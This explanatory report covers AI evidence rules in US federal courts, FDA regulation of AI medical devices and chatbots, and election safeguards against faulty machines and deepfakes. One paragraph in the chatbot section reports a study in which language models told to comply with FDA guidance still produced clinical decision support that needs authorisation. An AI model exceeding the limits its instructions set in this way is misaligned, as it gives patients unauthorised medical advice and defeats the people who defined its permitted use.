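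If the judge finds this sufficient, the employee has to show that the recording is more likely than not authentic. According to the draft note, testimony from a witness with knowledge will not ordinarily be enough, because such a witness may sincerely believe in a fake. That reasoning fits a colleague who merely recognises the manager's voice. It fits the employee less well, because she knows whether she made the recording and the concern is that she may be lying. She still needs more than testimony, such as the phone itself or a cloud backup from the same evening. She may also need a forensic expert, which the company can probably afford more easily than she can. An expert can cost several thousand dollars per project, according to NAPCO's *The End of Reality?* (2025).

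Suppose the judge, after hearing all this, thinks there is a 45 percent chance the recording is genuine. Today it would still go to the jury, because a reasonable juror could believe it. Under Rule 901(c), the judge would exclude it. If the judge's estimates were accurate, the rule would keep out 55 fakes and 45 genuine recordings over 100 such cases. At 55 percent, the judge would admit the recording, and the company could still argue to the jury that it was a fake.

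Both drafts could apply in this case if the company ran the recording through an AI detector. The judge could consider the detector's score when deciding whether to admit the recording, even if the score itself were inadmissible, because most evidence rules do not bind judges on such preliminary questions. But if the company wanted to show the score to the jury without calling an expert, Rule 707 would probably apply to the detector.

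### From publication to postponement

The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish Rule 707 for comment, with the Department of Justice dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The comment period ran from 15 August 2025 to 16 February 2026, and the committee held two public hearings in January. It kept Rule 901(c) in reserve in case deepfakes became a problem in court.

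The agenda for the committee's May 2026 meeting mentions more than 70 written comments on Rule 707. According to the minutes, 59 arrived by the deadline. Of those, three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it.

The published version applied to "machine-generated" evidence, a term many commenters thought could cover far too much. An email, for example, is machine-generated in some sense. Exempting "simple scientific instruments" did not help much, because it was unclear which instruments were simple. Others wanted the committee to write new standards for machines instead of borrowing the ones for human experts. Capra resisted this because experts often use AI, so separate standards could subject a single piece of testimony to two different tests.

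Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) argued that proposed Rule 707 would probably encourage parties to introduce unreliable evidence. A rule on how to admit AI output without an expert does suggest that parties can do without one. The later draft addresses this by normally requiring an expert. The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* argues instead that the rule would stop parties from using AI to get around the safeguards for expert testimony.

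At the meeting on 7 May 2026, Shapiro said the Department of Justice would prefer no Rule 707, because the problem had not yet appeared in court. Federal defenders said they were already seeing AI evidence in their cases. Both sides may be describing their own experience accurately, since prosecutors who offer AI output may regard it as routine.

The committee was also divided over Rule 901(c). One member argued that judges have long dealt with forgeries that are hard to detect, and that people who present fakes in court are committing a crime. Another thought it would be a mistake to wait for a problem that was bound to reach the courts. Members also disagreed about how to define the forgeries the rule would cover. A rule limited to generative AI would require judges to know how an item was made before they knew whether it was fake. Covering every kind of forgery would avoid this, but Capra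 warned that it would disturb settled law, such as the law on social media posts.

The committee decided not to send either draft out for public comment and planned instead to consult technical experts and practising lawyers in the autumn. Furman had pointed out that Rule 901(c) could not take effect before December 2028 even if the committee published it that summer, so waiting another year probably makes December 2029 the earliest date. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put Rule 707 more than three years away. When the federal judiciary published its next set of proposed rules in August 2026, U.S. Courts' *Request for Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules and Forms* (2026) listed evidence amendments only to Rules 104 and 902, neither of which is about AI.

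### What judges have noticed

The committee waited on Rule 901(c) mainly because it could find few examples of courts dealing with deepfakes. It had asked the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, to survey judges, and the results are in the May agenda book of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026). In January 2026, 931 judges replied, a response rate of 45 percent. Fifteen said that a party in one of their cases had challenged a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake.

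Ten of the 15 had seen one such challenge in 2024 and 2025, one had seen two, and four had seen three or four. That makes 24 to 28 challenges among all the judges who replied, which may be slightly too high. The researchers could trace only four of the cases the judges mentioned, and one of them was a dispute about zooming in on a video that the court had already admitted.

The survey may greatly understate the problem for other reasons. It could count only fakes that someone suspected and challenged. It also covered only federal courts, while much of the temptation to use deepfakes may be in state courts, which handle most family disputes. UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)* gives the example of a parent who fabricates a recording of a spouse to win custody. A Virginia state judge quoted in Brinsa's essay called family cases a hotbed for fabricated images.

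In one of the traced cases, an informant in Texas gave the federal government false audiovisual evidence, which led to the indictment of an innocent person. Prosecutors later had the case dismissed without explaining why, and the court never ruled on whether the evidence was authentic, so the original case file contained no record of the fabrication. The details came out in open court only in January 2026, when the informant was sentenced for obstruction of justice.

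Nobody has established that the informant used AI. Even if the informant did, Rule 901(c) would not have prevented the indictment, because the rules on admitting evidence do not apply to grand juries. The case is better evidence that court records miss fabrications than that the draft rule would catch them.

The survey also asked whether the rules on authenticity should change. Among judges who had never seen a deepfake challenge, 55 percent said yes, compared with five of the 15 who had seen one. Perhaps the judges who had seen one found that they could manage with the existing rules, though 15 is too few to be confident. Starling Lab (2026) recounts a talk to a Stanford class in which the speaker used the same survey to argue against a stricter standard, because it is unclear what evidence one would currently keep out.

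### Whether people can spot a fake

Leaving authenticity to the jury makes sense only if jurors can tell real recordings from fake ones, or at least know when they can't. Wang, Cerrone and Sevier tested this in a study whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026). They asked 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, to classify 28 images, videos, audio clips and passages of text as authentic or AI-generated.

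Participants did slightly worse than chance overall. They performed at chance on images and audio, and below it on video and text. They tended to accept synthetic images and audio as real and to dismiss genuine video and text as fake. Legal training did not help, and participants were most confident about the type of content they judged worst.

The study used only 28 items, so the exact scores may depend heavily on which ones the researchers chose. People at a trial can also consider other evidence, such as witnesses and the history of the file. But the study undermines the idea that a judge or juror can tell whether an item is authentic just by watching it closely. It also suggests that moving the decision from jury to judge will not help if the judge relies on the same impressions. A judge's advantage under Rule 901(c) would have to come from demanding better evidence of where the item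 came from.

Wang and colleagues propose making that evidence easier to get. A challenger who identified a "specific, articulable basis" for suspecting AI would shift the burden to the other side. This threshold seems lower than the committee's first step, and it would help people who have good reasons for suspicion but cannot afford an expert. It would also make genuine evidence easier to cast doubt on, and the study found that people already reject too much genuine video.

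The committee's experts were similarly pessimistic about detection. Its meeting in Boston on 15 October 2026 opened with a panel on deepfakes. According to Brinsa, Shira Anderson, a policy counsel at OpenAI, doubted that there would ever be a scientific method for detecting AI images. She also said that each company has its own watermarking system, so there is no universal way to check content. Devin Norder of Meta said that people cannot distinguish recent models' output from authentic media. Both have worked on provenance, so they know the alternatives to detection well but may also be inclined to favour them. The panel also included academic researchers, a scientist from NIST, a forensic examiner and a member of the federal defenders' staff.

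If Anderson is right, the case for judging a recording by its history is stronger, but the first step of Rule 901(c) is harder to satisfy. That may be one reason the panel did not settle the matter. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* cites concerns about the burden on litigators and how to define AI, and describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

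### "Sufficiently similar to the case at hand"

Rule 707 raises another difficulty for extending a standard from one use to another. Under the draft note, judges should consider whether a process has been validated in circumstances "sufficiently similar to the case at hand" and whether the training data represents the population involved. A program that is accurate in general may still fail this test.

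When the committee first backed work on the rules, Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules* (2024) mentioned the conclusions of DNA analysis software as one kind of evidence the rules might cover. A swab from the handle of a gun, for example, may contain DNA from several people. The software estimates how much more likely the mixture would be if the suspect had contributed to it than if the suspect had not.

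Suppose a laboratory tests the software on 500 mixtures, each with plenty of DNA from two or three known people, and it never wrongly implicates anyone. Those tests are good support for using it on a similar mixture from two people, but much weaker support for using it on a swab with traces from five people, in which the suspect's supposed share is 2 percent. With more contributors, more combinations of people could explain the result, and with so little DNA, some of the suspect's markers may not show up at all.

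A judge therefore needs to know the limits of the validation, such as the largest number of contributors and the smallest share that the laboratory tested. A technical standard could require every laboratory to test and publish these limits in the same way. Judges would still have to compare the limits with the sample, but would no longer have to work out for themselves what the tests had shown.

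The same reasoning applies to other AI evidence, though the limits differ. A facial recognition program tested on passport photographs may fail on dim footage from a car park. For a program that compares paintings, it might matter whether the tests included the artist's early work. Courts are a single use only in that a judge decides what to admit. The evidence comes from many fields, so a rule that covers all of it is in some ways a general rule. This helps explain why Rule 707 contains no pass marks and why the committee had so much trouble defining the rule's scope.

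### Tools that control how people record

A narrower approach, called controlled capture, is to control how people make a recording. Apps such as eyeWitness to Atrocities, which is meant for people documenting serious human rights abuses, work this way. Typically, the app takes the picture itself and does not accept files from elsewhere. It records the time and place, computes a hash of the file and sends a copy to storage that the user cannot alter. A court can later check the copy against the hash and ask the organisation that stored it who has had access.

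This would answer several of the eight suspicions on Capra's list, because the original file would exist and its history would have no gaps, but it would not show that the scene in front of the camera was real. It also helps only people who expect to need evidence and have the app ready. An investigator collecting testimony can plan ahead, but the employee whose manager suddenly admitted something in a corridor probably used whatever was on her phone. If judges came to expect controlled capture, her recording would look suspicious without it, as an unsigned photograph does when signatures are common.

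Individual states could try different approaches before the federal committee acts. In January 2025, the Utah Supreme Court Advisory Committee on the Rules of Evidence (2025) listed its own Rules 707 and 901 as in draft. State courts may also see more fabricated evidence than federal courts and so learn faster which rules work. But many states model their evidence rules on the federal ones, which Furman mentioned as a reason for the federal committee not to wait too long.

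### Why high stakes were not enough

Federal courts clearly have only one of the four features that make a use a good place to start, an authority in charge. Known deepfake challenges are too rare for judges to learn much from them. Failures are hard to see, as the Texas case showed. The inputs also keep changing, because each generation of AI models produces more convincing fakes. The severity of the possible harm did not make up for the missing features, and it may have made the committee more cautious, since a bad rule could exclude a recording that would have cleared a defendant.

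The delay also weakens the argument that narrow rules are quicker to write. Europe's committee on AI standards had to reconcile the views of hundreds of experts from many industries. The American evidence committee has nine voting members and deals only with courts, but it still could not agree on whether there was a problem or what to call it.

Both drafts set out who must prove what, and how convincingly. Neither is a technical standard that says how to test facial recognition software or how a camera should protect its signing key. A standards body could write those requirements without waiting for the committee, and police forces could start buying cameras that meet them. The rules would still affect demand for such a standard. As long as a witness who recognises a voice is enough to get a recording admitted, lawyers have little reason to pay for stronger proof unless they expect a jury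 to doubt the witness. Rule 901(c) would give them a reason, but only in cases where the other side had already produced evidence of a fake.

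## Medical devices: approval for a stated use

Medicine already has much of what the American courts lacked. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep a medical device off the market, and makers sometimes agree with it on numerical pass marks before a trial begins. By September 2026 it had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive. It authorises each one for a stated use, so these devices are a good test of how well a strict, narrow regime works within its field and what happens at the edge of it.

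### How the stated use determines the evidence

The FDA's authority over a product depends mainly on what the product is for. Northeastern University's *New Published FDA Guidance* tells researchers to look at the intended use and the claims being tested rather than the object or software itself. For example, software that analyses a retina is a medical device if it is meant to find disease, but not if it is meant to unlock a door.

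The FDA sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate risk) and Class III (high risk). The maker of a moderate-risk device can usually take the 510(k) route, which requires showing that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. If no suitable comparison exists, the maker can file a De Novo application, which must show that the device is safe and effective in its own right. High-risk devices generally need a fuller review.

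Nearly all AI devices have come through 510(k) (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025, *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*). That route does not require a maker to enrol patients and record how the device performs on them. A scan-reading device with little evidence behind it can therefore become the comparison for a second one, and the second for a third. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* describes this problem. About 78 percent of those devices are in radiology.

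### A trial with numerical pass marks

The strongest example of a pass mark comes from the De Novo application for IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in 2018. IDx-DR looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. It was the first AI system in any field of medicine to make a diagnosis without a clinician also interpreting the image. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports the trial behind the decision.

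Ten primary care sites enrolled 900 people who had diabetes but no history of retinopathy. Staff at each site who had never photographed an eye took the pictures for the software after four hours of training. Expert photographers then took wider, stereoscopic pictures of the same patients, and specialists graded those without seeing the software's output. The company that made the system paid for the trial, but an outside firm held the software and the results until the end. The analysis covered the 819 participants with complete results.

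| Measure | Rate the trial had to rule out | Target | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of diseased patients found) | 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Specificity (share of other patients cleared) | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |

The estimated sensitivity was above the 85 percent target, but the confidence interval extends below it, so the trial did not establish that the true figure was above 85 percent. The formal test only had to rule out 75 percent. A standard that requires "85 percent sensitivity" should specify whether the estimate must exceed 85 percent, whether the trial must establish that the true figure does, or whether the trial need only rule out a lower figure. It should also specify how many patients with the disease the trial must include, which in this case was 198.

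The system missed 25 of those 198 patients, or about one in eight, though it found every case of the most severe forms. That may still be better than much existing care. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining the eye directly found 33, 34 and 73 percent of cases, and fewer than half of Americans with diabetes get eye exams as often as recommended.

The FDA authorised the system to detect "more than mild" retinopathy in adults aged 22 or over who had diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. The system was not meant to detect glaucoma, and it did not flag six of the eleven participants who had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of that disease. But a patient who hears that the system found nothing may assume that their eyes are healthy.

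*Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that the system, now sold as LumineticsCore, is in more than 1,000 clinics by its maker's count. The maker accepts liability by contract, which the article calls exceptional. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety of generative AI devices.

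Rival systems have followed. In *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) tested their company's system in three prospective studies with more than 1,200 patients. The researchers screened for the same "more than mild" disease in patients with no previous diagnosis, so a clinic comparing the two systems at least has evidence on the same question for both.

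### Other clinics and other cameras

A device that passes one test may perform differently elsewhere. An almost identical version of IDx-DR had scored 97 percent sensitivity on a laboratory dataset, ten points higher than in the clinics. Abràmoff and colleagues expected a drop and give three likely reasons. In the clinics, specialists judged the software against pictures that experts had taken and that covered more than twice as much of the retina, while newly trained staff took the software's own pictures. The trial also recruited patients before anyone took their pictures, which left less room for a biased selection of cases than a laboratory dataset does, although partway through it sought out people with high blood sugar to get enough patients with the disease. The drop therefore reflects both a stricter test and conditions that any clinic would face.

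Clinics also differ in their patients, and one with many elderly patients should expect more failed pictures than the trial's average of 4 percent. Of the 73 people whose results could not be analyzed, 48 percent had clouded lenses or lenses that nobody could grade, compared with 10 percent of the others. Some of these failures came from the reference pictures, not the software, but patients with cataracts also needed more attempts at a usable picture and more often needed drops to widen the pupil. A clinic needs a plan for patients whose pictures fail, since ten of the 33 people whose pictures the software rejected had the disease.

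Accuracy does not always fall, though. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, which summarises earlier work on retinal AI, cites a study in which a rival system, EyeArt, detected 95.7 percent of referable cases across 30,405 consecutive screening episodes in England. Another system worked in a screening study in Zambia. The English figure is not directly comparable with 87.2 percent, because the target condition and the reference standard differed. England also has a national screening programme whose staff routinely photograph eyes, so EyeArt had some of the advantages that IDx-DR had in the laboratory.

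The same review describes a randomised trial in which autonomous AI raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed screening to 100 percent. IDx-DR was originally authorised only for patients aged 22 and older, so its maker could not extend the claim to teenagers based on the adult trial alone. This restriction is inconvenient, but it makes the limits of the evidence clear.

Regulators know less about how a device performs after the trial. Malek reports in *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that in September 2025 the FDA was still asking the public for practical ways to measure AI devices' performance in use. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that academic medical centres scrutinise AI tools closely themselves. Hospitals without the staff to do this presumably rely more on the vendor. Owens thinks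 vendors should make sure their products keep working well, but says this is "not always happening".

### Approving updates in advance

Makers often want to retrain a model after it goes on sale, but a significant change normally needs a new authorisation. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA approve a defined set of changes beforehand. The maker can then introduce those changes without a new marketing application for each, as Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan should contain the planned modifications, the method for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact.

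Suppose that a company has authorisation for a retinal screening system with one tabletop camera, camera A, and expects clinics to start buying camera B. The only modification in its plan is to retrain the model so that it also works with camera B. The disease, the patients and the staff stay the same. The plan's method is to test each new version on 200 diseased and 600 healthy patients per camera, using pictures the developers have never seen. The company may release a version only if sensitivity reaches 85 percent and specificity 82.5 percent on both cameras. The main risk in the impact assessment is that training for camera B could make the system worse on camera A, and the company promises to keep the old version ready to restore.

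The first retrained model finds 184 of the 200 diseased patients with camera B (92 percent) but only 166 of 200 with camera A (83 percent). The combined figure of 87.5 percent looks fine, but the model fails, because the plan sets the mark for each camera. A second attempt finds 178 and 174, and its specificity is also high enough. The company can now release it without going back to the FDA. (With 200 diseased patients, the margin of error is still about five points either way, so the plan has the same ambiguity as the original pass mark.)

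A switch to a handheld camera would be much harder to fit into such a plan. The company behind IDx-DR has built a successor that uses one. According to *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, the new camera takes one picture per eye instead of two, with less contrast and less of the retina in view. The company ran a new study at eight primary care sites in 2023. A new study seems right, since the change affected both the model and the information it receives.

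The FDA accepted the first change control plans in 2020, before Congress had explicitly authorised them, and published formal guidance years later. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) treats this as a precedent for how generative AI policy might develop. The plans are less suited to devices built on another developer's general-purpose model, because that developer may change the model without consulting the device maker. The FDA has asked whether contracts and technical controls could help device makers detect and respond to such changes.

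### Recalls and missing reports

Lee and colleagues matched 950 authorised AI devices to FDA recall records in November 2024 and found that 60 (6.3 percent) accounted for 182 recall events. About 43 percent of those events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the largest category, with 109 events.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices up to August 2024, of which 43, or 4.8 percent, were recalled. The median time to recall was 15 months. The most common problem recorded among recalled devices was usage, which includes people not using the software as its maker expected. This fits the retinopathy trial, where the result depended on staff training and a procedure for retaking bad pictures, neither of which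 a pass mark for the software alone would cover.

Both studies link recalls to missing clinical evidence, but they disagree about how strongly.

| Evidence reported for the device | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical performance study | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No clinical performance study | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

These figures from Ren and colleagues suggest a threefold difference, but the gap is smaller after adjusting for other factors. They estimate that a typical radiology device with no safety reports against it has a 4.9 percent chance of recall within a year without a clinical study and a 3.7 percent chance with one, though the ranges are wide and overlap. One of those factors is whether the device includes hardware. Devices that combine software with equipment had a recall rate of 12.1 percent, compared with 2.1 percent for software alone,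 and equipment can fail for reasons unrelated to AI. Lee and colleagues adjusted for a different set of factors and found that devices without validation still had nearly three times the odds of recall. Clinical studies probably help, but it is unclear from these data by how much.

A low recall rate is also weak evidence of safety, since the FDA and the manufacturer must hear about a problem before they can act on it. Manufacturers must report adverse events, while health professionals may do so voluntarily. Ren and colleagues searched those reports and safety notices from 18 European countries, and found nothing for 826 of the 903 devices, including 22 of the 43 that were recalled. About half the recalls therefore came without any warning that an outsider could find in these databases, although the search matched company and device names and may have missed some reports.

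Some failures of AI devices are hard to notice. If a retinal screener misses signs of disease, the patient goes home, and a specialist who finds advanced disease two years later may not connect it with the earlier result.

This makes one of the FDA's recent ideas risky. In an August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI, the FDA asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices through the FDA, strongly supports this trade, which would save those companies money. Its *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) argues that a study before sale tests only one version of a model on one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures nobody predicted. Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) says that the FDA has offered this kind of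 trade before but has been reluctant to make it in practice, and that the monitoring may require new legal powers.

The trade could work if monitoring meant checking results instead of waiting for complaints. One suggestion in the discussion paper is for clinicians to review samples of a device's real outputs. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 patients with a system like IDx-DR, 240 of them have the disease, and a specialist re-examines one in 20 of the patients the software clears. At 87 percent sensitivity, the specialist would expect to find one or two missed cases. If sensitivity had fallen to 70 percent, the expected number would be three or four. One clinic could mistake that difference for chance. A hundred clinics pooling their results would expect about 156 missed cases at the higher sensitivity and 360 at the lower one, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The checks would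 therefore be most useful if the FDA or the maker collected the results centrally, and someone would have to pay the specialists.

### Software that advises doctors, and wellness products

The monitoring rules apply only to devices, and since 2016 US law has excluded from that category software that advises health professionals, if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work from medical information of the kind found in patient records or clinical guidelines. It must support a professional's judgement without replacing it, and the professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these conditions.

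The guidance softens the third condition. A program that gives one specific answer instead of a list of options would normally count as a device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. The FDA's example is software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems from ordinary data. If the same software predicted a heart problem in the next 24 hours, the FDA would still regulate it. People rely too heavily on automated suggestions when they are in a hurry, and a doctor with little time cannot properly check the reasoning.

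Makers can design products to stay outside these boundaries. Software that drafts a diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings can escape enforcement, unlike software that reads the scan itself. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises device companies, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". This isn't always bad, because a company that leaves the scan to a radiologist to avoid the rules keeps a person in charge of the most difficult step. It is worse when a company changes only the product's description and not what the product does.

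Wellness products are more open to that kind of change. The law excludes software intended solely to encourage a healthy lifestyle, and in January 2026 the FDA relaxed its policy on related hardware. Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026) says the policy now expressly covers non-invasive wearables that estimate blood pressure, blood glucose and similar measures, provided their outputs are for wellness only and the wearables do not replace an authorised device. Someone with diabetes could still use a wearable's glucose reading to decide what to eat or how much insulin to take, even if the packaging advises against it.

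### Chatbots that make no medical claim

General-purpose chatbots are the largest gap. Under the FDA's decision-support guidance, software that gives medical recommendations to patients rather than professionals meets the definition of a device. But MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots do not currently fall under the FDA's purview. A general-purpose chatbot that tells asthma patients which drug to take is not a device, although an app sold for that purpose would be. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* notes that the public increasingly uses these models for health decisions, despite disclaimers telling people not to use them for clinical decisions.

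An explicit instruction may not keep a model within its stated use. In *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024) told two popular models to comply with the FDA's guidelines and gave them a range of scenarios. Both readily produced decision support that would need authorisation. Those models are now old, and newer ones may follow such instructions better, but a company that relies on instructions to define its product's use would need to test whether the model follows them.

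An opinion piece in Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, argues against regulating AI mental health chatbots as devices, on the grounds that their advice does not amount to a clinical relationship or a personalised diagnosis. It adds that companies are already building in safeguards, such as recognising distress and guiding users towards professional care. These safeguards are worthwhile, but no authority has set a standard for how well they must work. The argument about diagnosis is also weaker when people describe their own symptoms and ask what to do. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a non-profit for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health.

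When such a product counts as a device, the FDA's discussion paper proposes rating each of its functions on two scales, one for how far it directs or takes action and one for the harm a wrong answer could do. According to Innolitics, suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital ranks high. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not lower the ranking. The FDA would also consider how a conversation is likely to develop, because a chat that begins with general information can end with instructions.

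A chatbot can receive far more kinds of question than any trial could include. The paper therefore borrows from how medicine assesses doctors, with broad tests of knowledge and safe behaviour followed by checks in realistic settings. One check would run the system alongside normal care without showing anyone its answers. The tests would cover the finished product as patients or doctors use it, not just the underlying model. Model developers could voluntarily file confidential information with the FDA for device makers to cite, much like the shared module of developer evidence that McDermid and colleagues propose for safety cases. The paper acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose".

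In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce objects to testing for general competence. It prefers tests of specific tasks under the intended conditions of use, which would be closer to the retinopathy trial. It also warns that sharp lines between risk categories would lead makers to design around the lines instead of the actual risk, and it wants requirements to rise gradually with risk. That would help among devices, but it would not remove the sharpest line, which is between devices and other products.

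None of this is policy yet. The FDA offers *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* as a basis for discussion and leaves open whether it would need new powers. Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reports that the comment period closed in October 2026 after hundreds of responses. The number of generative devices the FDA has authorised is unclear. The health department told MedTech Dive that there were none, but Innolitics says that in December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, which uses a language model under a clinician's supervision. Both accounts may be right if the department does not count UpDoc as generative, since Innolitics describes it as a conversation wrapped around a fixed protocol.

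Covington points out that the paper leaves open which generative functions are devices. Until the FDA decides, a company that uses a clinical trial to sell a medical chatbot will have to pay for the trial and then compete with general chatbots that answer the same questions without one.

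## Elections: a high-stakes use without a single authority

An election can go wrong because machines miscount the votes or because voters believe something false when they vote. The United States has a written standard and a certifying body for voting machines, but no body has similar authority over the advertisements, posts and videos that voters see. Anyone can publish these, people disagree about which ones do harm, and the First Amendment protects most political speech.

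### Testing the machines and checking the count

The Help America Vote Act requires the US Election Assistance Commission (EAC) to accredit test laboratories and certify voting equipment. The laboratories test each system against the Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG), which EAC's *Certified Voting Systems* (2026) describes as specifications for functionality, accessibility and security. After certification, a state still has to approve the system, and officials have to buy it and train staff. States can choose whether to take part, and EAC's *Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG) Migration* (2025) says the guidelines bind only where state law requires them. But most states use them in some form, according to the equipment maker ES&S's *Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

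Even here, a new standard takes a long time to reach voters. The EAC adopted version 2.0 in February 2021 but did not certify the first system under it until July 2025, according to the system's maker, Hart InterCivic (2025). Two federal general elections took place in between. By April 2026, six states had approved the system, according to Hart InterCivic (2026). Older systems can stay in use, so counties did not have to wait for the new ones.

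Certification cannot rule out a fault on election day, so a risk-limiting audit checks the result itself. Officials draw paper ballots at random and read them by hand until the sample gives strong evidence that the reported winner really won. If the evidence never becomes strong enough, they count every ballot by hand, and that count replaces the machines' result. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will let a wrong result stand.

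Suppose the machines report that a candidate beat a single opponent by 55 percent to 45, and the risk limit is 5 percent. The auditors start with a score of 1. For each ballot they draw for the reported winner, they multiply the score by 0.55/0.5, or 1.1. For each ballot for the opponent, they multiply it by 0.45/0.5, or 0.9. They stop when the score reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the risk limit. If the race was really a tie, the score would not grow on average, because

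$$0.5 \times 1.1 + 0.5 \times 0.9 = 1$$

The chance that it ever reaches 20 would then be at most one in 20, and even lower if the reported winner had actually lost. If the reported result is right, the auditors need to check about 600 ballots on average, however many people voted. For a result of 51 to 49, they would need about 15,000.

Auditors can read far fewer ballots if the machine records how it interpreted each one, because they can compare those records with the paper ballots. An error that turns a vote for the loser into a vote for the winner changes the margin by two votes, so a false 10-point lead would need errors in at least 5 percent of the records. The chance that $n$ randomly chosen records include none of those errors is at most $0.95^n$, which falls below 5 percent at 59 ballots. For a 2-point lead, auditors would need to check 299 ballots. If they find errors, they have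 to read more.

Neither method works unless the paper ballots are complete and show what voters chose. This is one reason for the guidelines to cover audit trails, as they have since the first version in 2005, according to the EAC's *VVSG 1.0 vs. VVSG 2.0* (2025). But auditors don't need to know what could go wrong inside the machine, because the same sample would expose either a programming mistake or a hack that changed the outcome. No similar check exists for a fake video, because there is no record of how people would have voted if they had not seen it.

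### The technology companies' promises

In February 2024, 27 technology companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok, signed the Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections*. They made eight commitments, among them to develop tools such as watermarks, detect deceptive election content on their platforms, and tell the public what they were doing.

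A year later, the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, checked what the companies had reported. The companies had been given three opportunities to report: a letter from the chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, an update for the accord's website, and a request from the Brennan Center. About 85 percent answered the senator, but only 12 of the 27 answered the Brennan Center. Across the three opportunities, companies that responded addressed an average of 66 percent of the commitments. *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) accepted their claims without verifying them, so "met" meant only that a company had described fulfilling a commitment. X, for example, told the senator that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but gave no specific mechanism.

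The accord had no agreed measures of progress and gave outsiders no way to audit the companies. The Brennan Center suggested that signatories to any future accord pay into a common fund for independent audits. This would be a step towards the EAC's system of accredited laboratories, but the auditors would still need something to test. They could start with labelling, since Indicator's audits of platforms showed that an outsider can measure it by posting AI content and counting how much of it gets labelled. A commitment to "respond effectively to deceptive content" is much harder to test, because the auditor would first have to decide what was deceptive.

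### Deepfake laws in court

By mid-2026, 31 states had laws on political deepfakes, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* (2026), up from 20 after the 2024 campaign. Congress had not passed one. WashU Law's *Political Media* explains that most states require a disclosure, while Minnesota bans unauthorised deepfakes of candidates if the person circulating them intends to injure the candidate or influence the election. Many of the laws apply only close to an election.

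California's AB 2839 went further than a disclosure rule by letting anyone who received "materially deceptive" election content sue for damages. Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies, challenged the law together with the satirical site the Babylon Bee and another plaintiff. In August 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck it down in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025). The court accepted that the state had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes. The law, however, applied to speech because of its topic, punished fakes that could harm a candidate but not flattering ones, and set easier terms for candidates and broadcasters than for other speakers. These distinctions triggered strict scrutiny, which required the state to use the least restrictive means available. California had not shown that fact-checking, defamation suits and other alternatives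 would fail.

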